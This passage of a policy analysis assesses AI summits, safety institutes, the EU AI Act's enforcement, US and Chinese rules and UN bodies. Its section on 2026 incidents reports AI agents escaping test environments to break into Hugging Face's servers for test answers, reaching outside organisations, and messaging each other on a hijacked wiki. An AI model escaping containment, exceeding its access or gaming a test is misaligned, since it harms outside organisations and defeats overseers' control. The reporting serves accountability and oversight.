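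The current programme looks much like what the OECD was already doing. According to the co-chairs' summary of that meeting (GPAI, 2026), ministers want better tracking of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, more analysis of AI agents, a larger catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and improvements to the reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct. The OECD had a policy database and a collection of tools years before the merger, so much of this would probably have gone ahead without GPAI. The ministers "commended GPAI's accomplishments", but they were assessing their own organisation, as the experts had in 2022.

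The founders of the new partnership wanted more members from low- and middle-income countries, and Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told Science|Business that "Africa is a focus". The merger brought together 44 countries, and the only two to join since, Malta and Saudi Arabia in February 2026, are both rich. Senegal is still the only African member. New members must show that they actively promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that existing members don't apply this condition very strictly.

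Poorer countries could still benefit without joining. GPAI is developing an AI policy toolkit with countries and organisations outside its membership. If one of those countries uses the toolkit to write a law or procurement rule, GPAI will have much better evidence that its work is useful than it had in its first four years.

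## Institutions and rules that followed from the summits

The AI summits have no staff between meetings, so their results last only if somebody else takes them over, which has happened at least four times. Bletchley led to a regular scientific report on AI safety. Around the same time, Britain and the US announced AI safety institutes, which later became part of an international network. The EU and California now have rules on safety frameworks like those that companies promised in Seoul, and a foundation launched in Paris has begun to make grants. Of the four, the scientific report depended most on a summit. The institutes and the frameworks had begun before the summits took them up, and the foundation has given away little so far.

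### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments commissioned a report on what scientists know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. AI changed so quickly that the writers also published two updates between the editions.

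More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, so governments can object to a finding but can't delete it. This probably helps explain why the report still discusses biological weapons and loss of control, which the summit declarations no longer discuss. But a government doesn't agree to anything by nominating a panel member. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

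Eighteen industry organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed the second edition, so the makers of leading models could comment on an assessment of their own products. The edition lists about 30 organisations as civil society reviewers, though one of them, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry.

The report has lost an important backer, the US. Its panel was open to the 30 nations invited to Bletchley, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations nominated someone to the panel, including China but not the US. American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, Bengio said.

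It is unclear why. The US may have disliked the findings, or it may have been pulling out of international efforts generally, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. But it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration less than three weeks after the report came out, so it wasn't refusing every international text on AI. Unlike the report, that declaration names no severe risks.

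The second edition is also narrower than the first, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. According to Tanner and colleagues, it covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs.

There is little evidence that any government has used the *International AI Safety Report* to make a decision. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and Australia's government has put the 2026 edition on its website and named its panel member, Liming Zhu. This shows that officials circulate the report, but a regulator citing one of its findings as the reason for a rule would be much better evidence that governments use it.

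India's example is discouraging. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, wrote a foreword to the second edition that picked out "dangerous capability thresholds and 'if-then' safety commitments" as practical approaches. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply particular safeguards if a model reaches a given level of ability. The New Delhi Declaration, which his government negotiated as summit host around the same time, contains neither capability thresholds nor if-then commitments.

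The report may be more useful as common ground between rivals. Chatham House argues that venues led by scientists can make AI less political and build trust in scientific findings across geopolitical divides. China's continued involvement supports this argument, but the American withdrawal counts against it.

Without the Bletchley summit, the International AI Safety Report would probably not exist. France and Canada had proposed a similar panel in 2018, but GPAI, which grew out of that proposal, never produced a regular assessment, and the UN's panel started later. The report also depends heavily on Britain. Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat role with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the British state owns the copyright. If a future British government lost interest, another government would have to volunteer to take over its role.

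### The safety institutes and their network

The summits deserve less credit for the AI safety institutes themselves. Velasco notes in *The AI Summit Series* that governments announced the first ones before Bletchley. Britain's institute took over the work of a taskforce the government had set up earlier in 2023. Governments may have announced the institutes sooner to have something to show at the summit, but Britain at least was already funding this kind of work.

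The network of institutes has a clearer link to a summit. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU endorsed a statement of intent on cooperation between institutes, and the network started six months later, in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the US, and all except Kenya had endorsed the Seoul statement. NIST, the American standards agency, expected the network to help members align their methods and "minimize duplication of resources". Governments with institutes would probably have cooperated without the summit, but perhaps in pairs rather than as a network.

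Governments have since dropped "safety" from several institutions' names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links that change to a sharper focus on national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

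The work may not have changed with the names. The network kept the same ten members, and the institutes were already testing advanced models before the renamings. NIST made what looks like a more substantial change in 2026, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations, the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to innovation and adoption.

The US stayed in the network even after it stopped backing the safety report. A government that dislikes talk of AI risk can probably support measurement more easily than a safety report, because businesses also want reliable tests before they buy AI systems.

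Much of the network's practical work is making tests comparable. Suppose two institutes test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. One lets the model work for an hour with software tools, while the other gives it a single attempt and no tools. They could easily reach opposite conclusions, and the model's developer could quote whichever it preferred. Members have run joint tests to find such differences.

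AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance on best practice, also completed in 2026. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring consistent, and "elicitation", which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The network met in Seoul that year, alongside a machine learning conference, and plans to work next on testing AI agents.

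This is real coordination, but it is slow and limited. The guidance took more than a year and a half, and the outside evaluators it advises can ignore it. The network also doesn't include China. Comparable tests are only a first step towards the shared risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul in 2024, because governments would still have to agree on which results make a model too dangerous to release.

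INESIA, France's institute and a member of the network, sensibly suggests that evaluators with limited time first settle which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. AISI gives no example of a company or government that acted differently because of the network's results. Such an example would be far better evidence of the network's value than another guidance document.

### From company promises to legal duties

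In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 now requires large developers of frontier AI to write, publish and comply with one. New York has a similar law, and seven other states have introduced similar bills, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* The EU takes a less direct approach. Its AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in 2025 gives companies a way to meet them.

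| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Twenty companies that chose to sign | Companies that choose to sign; the rules on severe risks cover only the most advanced models | Large frontier developers |
| Managing risks | Publish a framework and apply it | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, secure information | Write, publish and comply with a framework |
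| Reporting incidents | No promise | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, to a state emergency office |
| Legal force | None | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a binding law | Binding |

The biggest change is that a large developer can now break California law by ignoring its own framework, which was previously only a promise. This matters more as companies loosen their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had "put a durable alternative in place". The new laws could become that alternative, though Bengio and colleagues thought in February 2026 that it was too early to assess the laws' effect on companies' practices or on the risks.

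It is less certain that lawmakers got the idea from Seoul. Velasco and colleagues write in their memo that the EU's code built on commitments from the summits. They were well placed to know, because Bengio, one of the memo's many writers, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. But they wrote before the Paris summit, when the code was unfinished, and they don't identify any provision that came from Seoul.

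Lawmakers could also have borrowed the idea directly from companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so a Californian legislator could easily have learned about frameworks from them rather than from the summit.

The Seoul summit probably contributed most by making frameworks more common. Twelve developers had one by the end of February 2025, up from three before the summit. This would have made lawmakers' job easier, because companies can't easily call a framework impractical when many of them have already written one, and lawmakers could use the existing frameworks as examples of what to require. This explanation is plausible, but only drafting records or testimony from the people who wrote the laws could confirm it.

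Bengio and colleagues' list of companies that had signed the EU's code by December 2025 adds a little evidence. Eight of the 27 had also signed the Seoul commitments, including IBM and Mistral, neither of which had published a proper framework by the Paris deadline. The EU therefore got a new promise from two companies that had not kept their earlier one, although Mistral still had no published framework in July 2026. Meta, which did publish a framework, is not on the list, so a voluntary code evidently doesn't attract every company even when a binding law backs it.

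In China, 17 companies made safety pledges through a national industry alliance in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the alliance updated the pledges in 2025. The timing is consistent with some influence from the summit. But the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul never published the frameworks they had promised there, so Chinese companies may simply prefer to make promises at home.

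### Current AI's pledges and spending

Current AI is a nonprofit that funds open AI tools and data meant to serve the public. Its launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), announced a $400 million investment at the Paris summit. The funders include the French government, Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur Foundation and the AI Collaborative, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Fortune (2025) reported that Current AI hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

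Seventeen months later, total commitments were still just over $400 million, judging by The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, giving $3.2 million, less than 1% of the money pledged, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The grants support, among other things, datasets for more than 50 African languages and offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their own territory.

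Besides making grants, Current AI has worked with an Indian government language unit on a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In July 2026 it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks.

A new foundation needs time to hire people and choose projects, so slow spending doesn't prove failure. Ayah Bdeir, the foundation's chief executive, told TechCrunch that "scale is not always the measure". That is reasonable for a dataset for a small language, but harder to accept for the whole foundation, which set itself a $2.5 billion target and wants to offer a public alternative to the big companies' models.

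The summit gave Current AI its launch date and a host government willing to contribute €100 million. It is harder to say how much of the other money was new, because large foundations make grants every year and might have given some of it to similar projects without a summit.

### How much credit the summits deserve

These cases support a better defence of the summits than the declarations do. The argument is that a summit gives officials and companies a deadline for producing something that others can build on. A declaration may change nothing while a report commissioned at the same meeting continues for years. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast made a similar argument, counting the network of institutes and the companies' willingness to test their models as real but incomplete achievements. He pointed out that the eradication of smallpox and the treaty protecting the ozone layer had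 also looked messy to the people involved.

Summits cost little, which strengthens this case. If the Seoul deadline helped even one large jurisdiction pass a workable law a year earlier, the summit was probably worth holding.

Velasco argues that the Seoul company commitments "simply could not have occurred" in a forum centred on states, such as the G7. This seems too strong, since the White House had already obtained promises from 15 companies, and at least 20 developers have published reports under the G7's own process. The summit added developers from more regions.

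Critics can reply that the summits mostly adopted work that was already under way. Companies wrote the first frameworks, and Britain set up its taskforce before it held a summit. The best evidence that frameworks affect behaviour is that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. That evidence has little to do with the Seoul summit, since the best-known cases are Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had frameworks by then.

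The safety report can be traced to Bletchley, but looking only at successes like this one overlooks the summit plans that led nowhere, such as the ministers' proposals for risk thresholds. The same experts also worked on several of these efforts. Bengio chairs the safety report, helped draft the EU's code, co-chairs the UN panel and co-wrote the memo praising the summits. People like him might have pressed the same ideas on governments in some other forum.

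The critics are mostly right about where the ideas came from, but an idea is much more useful when twelve companies follow it and a law requires it than when only three companies follow it. Earlier work also doesn't explain why governments finally commissioned a scientific report at Bletchley, or why six companies published frameworks within nine days of each other in February 2025. In both cases, responsibility was specific: Bengio had to deliver the report, and each company had to publish a document under its own name. The ministers' work on thresholds also had a deadline, but 27 countries and the EU shared responsibility for it, so no single government had to answer for it when the deadline passed.

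## What national and EU governments have done with law

A government with an AI law can make a company answer questions, which no summit host can do. The EU has so far done little more than that with its law. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and in early December it was still reading the answers to its first questions. The US federal government relies on voluntary access to new models, and China's binding rules mostly concern what AI services may show the public. The European law faced its first real test in 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of several outside organisations.

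### What the EU requires of model developers

The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Each developer must keep documentation for authorities and for businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

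Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models could pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. These include help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building such a model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Governments at Bletchley had warned of several of these dangers.

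Most of these developers have signed the Code of Practice, whose terms are much the same as the Seoul commitments. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting model misbehavior that causes no measurable harm.

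### How the Commission enforces these duties

Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million.

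Companies must answer the Commission's formal requests for information. If a company doesn't, the Commission can issue a second request and then fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More serious cases follow a procedure that came into force on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists the procedure's main parts, including independent experts for evaluations, access to the case file and a chance for the company to respond to preliminary findings. These safeguards will delay any fine, but they should also make it harder to overturn in court.

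The European Commission prefers talking to developers over punishing them. It calls private "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and it told developers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". This makes the law's effects hard to see from outside, because a developer that fixes a problem after a private conversation leaves no public trace. The lack of fines therefore doesn't show whether the law has had an effect.

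The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. She didn't name the companies.

In the same week, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It picked companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The duty to publish a summary was a year old, but many developers had supplied only sketchy information or none. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories also failed to publish a proper framework. On this evidence, the legal duty, which nobody could yet enforce, did not work much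 better than the voluntary Seoul commitments.

The AI Office is small for the job. It has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission wants 38 more people for enforcement, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise a letter urging the Commission to use its powers, wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

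### The postponed rules on high-risk uses

A much larger part of the AI Act deals with high-risk uses of AI, and most of it does not apply yet. According to the Council of the European Union, these rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. In 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months, so those due in August 2026 will start in December 2027.

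The delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Some transparency rules also began on time, including one that requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. People already assessed by AI systems, such as welfare applicants, lose the most from the delay. The treatment of welfare applicants was among Amnesty's main complaints about the New Delhi summit.

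EU legislators postponed a legal deadline, but they had to change the law in public to do so, and companies know when the postponed rules will apply. By contrast, ministers let the Seoul summit's deadline for risk thresholds pass without comment.

### The United States: voluntary access and unpassed bills

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It creates a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. It also directs the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate voluntary efforts to find and patch software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that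 federal agencies must also strengthen their own systems against AI-enabled attacks.

It is unclear what the government will do with its 30 days. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing, and that it puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge while NIST is only consulted. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American member of the network of safety institutes, already had its own agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Those agreements may or may not be connected to the 30-day arrangement.

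The order is a state-led effort, but it binds developers no more than the testing promises at Bletchley did. A company can refuse access without breaking any rule. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy experts, describes current access as something each company grants at its own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

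Some proposals would make access compulsory. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the US. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Nguyen and colleagues think this could work but worry about companies paying for their own evaluators, as bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They want AI companies to have no part in funding the body that defines what "safe" means.

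Members of Congress have gone further on paper. By early December 2026 they had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article from Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what else they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government this power to block models without setting binding federal safety standards.
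- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

None of them is law, and each would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. For now, the binding American rules on frontier developers come from states such as California.

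### China: binding rules for public services

China had binding rules on generative AI before the EU did. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public in China must keep it from producing banned content, including calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and false information. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A provider that discovers illegal content must remove it, correct the model and report it. Regulators can order changes or suspend the service.

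These rules give the Chinese state power over companies before a product reaches many users, which the American order does not. Zhipu and MiniMax never published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, but neither can lawfully run a popular chatbot in China without going through this process. A domestic regulator that can stop a product gets more compliance from these companies than a summit did.

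China's AI rules mainly concern content and social stability, and a company can comply fully without testing whether its model could escape human control. The rules also don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. They wouldn't cover an accident inside a laboratory, although China's general cybersecurity laws would still apply.

### Who found out about the 2026 break-ins

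In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. In September, outside researchers made public two earlier incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

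| OpenAI incident | Who found it | Report to the EU's AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Yes |
| Takeover of a dormant German-language wiki, spring 2026 | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| Activity on the software registry RubyGems, May 2026 | Outside security researchers | None by mid-September |

The AI Act's reporting duty brought none of the three to light. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced that an AI agent was responsible, but didn't know whose model was behind it. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the model was one of its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI did report this breach to the AI Office, but Hugging Face had already made it public.

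The less famous cases are a better test of the reporting duty. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on the abandoned wiki for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. Reuters found that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything in public. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI never reported the case to the AI Office. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says a named Commission spokesman confirmed receiving a report, which is the stronger evidence. But he wouldn't say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

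In the RubyGems case, the researchers said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. It filed no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly, and the Act doesn't make clear how bad an incident must be to qualify. The Next Web identifies a more basic weakness in that a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

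### Who could demand answers, and who acted

The AI Act made its clearest difference after the incidents became public. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The questions covered, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. Under a purely voluntary commitment, the companies could have stopped at the first set of documents.

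The AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises the European Commission on enforcement. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the summits' safety report, is a member.

By then the companies had taken the most drastic steps themselves. OpenAI halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents. In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal system for reporting misbehaviour faster. The leaders of several major developers agreed that month to strengthen their safety work, after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination.

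It is hard to say how much the law contributed to this. OpenAI paused just as the Commission's powers took effect, but it was also dealing with an embarrassing breach and had good commercial reasons to prevent another. Current and former employees of AI companies were also criticising the companies in public. The formal requests did depend on the law, because the AI Office could not have compelled answers without the Act.

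None of the summits, GPAI or the network of safety institutes can demand information from a company. The EU's AI Office belongs to that network, but its authority over OpenAI comes entirely from the AI Act. A forum can offer a shared record. The OECD, which hosts GPAI, runs the incident database mentioned above, and each entry carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Such a database is useful for researchers, but it only includes incidents that someone else has made public.

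On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Almost five months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had not publicly opened a formal case or imposed a penalty over it.

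### Does the AI Act cover a model still being tested?

Any formal case will probably depend on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The test was internal and the model was unreleased, while the duty to report incidents applies to developers of models already on the market.

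One of several replies to this comes from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for smaller technology firms. OpenAI's agents ran on two models, and the Alliance points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI therefore had duties for that model, whatever the status of the other, which was unreleased. OpenAI answers that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible.

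The Commission could also object to OpenAI's precautions rather than the test itself. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion seems to have been written for planned trials, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to leave the test environment.

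In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) takes the middle position that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but future incidents may not be. Herbosch advises the AI Act's enforcers as a member of its scientific panel, so this is an informed view. OpenAI did report the breach, which also weakens the case for the exemption, though a cautious company might report an incident it believed to be exempt.

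The Commission's position looks fairly strong on GPT-5.6 Sol but is much weaker for incidents that involve only unreleased models. Such incidents may matter most, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Küsters contrasts AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report accidents that happen during testing. Unless it does, the public may learn of the next one only if a company chooses to disclose it.

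### What weakens AI law in practice

The exemption shows how narrow an AI law can be, and delay is another common problem. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until two years later. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission gained that power. The Seoul summit, by contrast, led willing companies to produce frameworks in less than nine months.

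Companies also try to soften laws while officials work out the details. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. They found that nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops on the Code of Practice were American companies, while some 350 civil society groups, academics and European businesses had more limited access. Some imbalance was inevitable, since the workshops were for model developers and most of the largest are American. Google, by contrast, complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers. Still, the companies' access to the workshops resembles their privileged access at the summits, and the Code they were discussing supports a binding law.

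Foreign governments apply pressure too. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Soares reports this alongside the civil society letter, whose signatories feared that the Commission would hesitate to impose penalties. The Commission still questioned American developers a few weeks later, but fining them would be a much harder test of whether it can withstand the pressure.

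Elections can also undo AI rules. The executive order that President Biden signed just before the Bletchley summit required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day in office in January 2025. In June 2026 he also replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. In his own order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump boasts of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration.

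The binding part of Biden's executive order lasted less time than the summit series has. A new president can cancel an executive order with a signature. A statute is harder to undo. Even to postpone the EU's high-risk rules, the Commission had to propose an amendment and get both the European Parliament and the member governments to agree.

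## What agreements between governments have done

Since 2023 governments have made or advanced at least five international agreements on AI, but none has so far legally forced a company or a state to do anything. Their main results are meetings, reports and plans for joint projects, which multistakeholder forums also produce. A treaty should still be harder to abandon than an executive order or a statute, because a government that leaves a treaty has to answer to its partners as well as its voters.

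### The UN Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member but has no power to adopt rules. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so neither the US nor China blocked it. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* explains that it is to meet for up to two days a year to discuss subjects ranging from safety to open-source AI.

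When the first session opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that it "gives every country a seat at the table", according to ITU (2026). The UN counts 163 national delegations, slightly fewer than early press reports suggested, so about thirty of its 193 members did not attend. Far more governments took part than have endorsed any summit declaration, and CADE reports that over 60 ministers came. The US took part only at working level. Its speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the EU's speaker warned against a race to the bottom.

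The session's main output was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Countries have very unequal infrastructure, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation to catch up.
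- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Governments are unlikely to object to these points in public, so agreement on them is little evidence that governments could agree on a rule. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups wanted the summary to include "red lines", such as bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical or biological weapons more dangerous. None of these bans is among the four areas. The summary also records only what two ambassadors heard, which makes it a weaker kind of text than a summit declaration, which governments endorse.

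The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Tanner and colleagues point out that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, while the scientific panel that advises it has a three-year term. Unless the General Assembly renews the Dialogue, the panel could outlast it.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise a closed discussion among policy experts, held two weeks after the Geneva session. More than one participant thought the Dialogue was the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape global AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and couldn't see where it would lead. Both views seem right, because a poorer country gains from a meeting it can attend without a host's invitation, even if the meeting decides nothing.

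### The UN's scientific panel

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its scope is much broader than that of the International AI Safety Report and includes jobs, democracy, the environment and child safety. The panel's first report, presented in Geneva, argues that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. For example, it estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The report also documents links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

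The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's work. This is a reasonable precaution for a body whose members need governments' approval. If the panel recommended licensing for advanced models, for example, governments that oppose licensing would have a reason to fight over its members. But it leaves a gap in the UN process, because neither the panel, which describes the problems, nor the Dialogue, which discusses them, has the job of proposing what governments should do. A forthcoming brief on how well different governance instruments work may partly fill this gap, since evidence that one kind of rule works better than another is useful even without a recommendation.

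Two days after the report was presented, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, questioned the panel's independence from industry and states. The report lists as its funders the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it includes no declarations of the panel members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is "not evidence of capture", but they don't think the public should have to take the panel's independence on trust.

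Their worry about states is harder to settle. Governments appointed the members from the secretary-general's shortlist, and the panel's secretariat sits in a UN office with its own policy aims. Nobody has said clearly whether governments can change the panel's text. They can at the UN's climate panel, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This can weaken findings, but it also makes them harder for governments to disown later.

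Tucker and colleagues also object to the report's evidence. The report warns that AI developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on their evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, because developers have the best access to their models, but the panel could explain how it allows for their bias. Although the panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreement, the report mostly presents a single view, with a note that "no member endorses every point".

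The complaint about members' interests is the strongest, because the AI panel could fix the problem quickly. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings, and the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its own experts' interests. But the climate panel has a committee that reviews such declarations in confidence, so publishing everything isn't the only respectable option. The critics aren't opponents of the AI panel, and one of them, Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

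### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the clearest attempt to make governments' promises about AI legally binding. States that join must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the convention takes a risk-based approach and covers AI systems from design to decommissioning.

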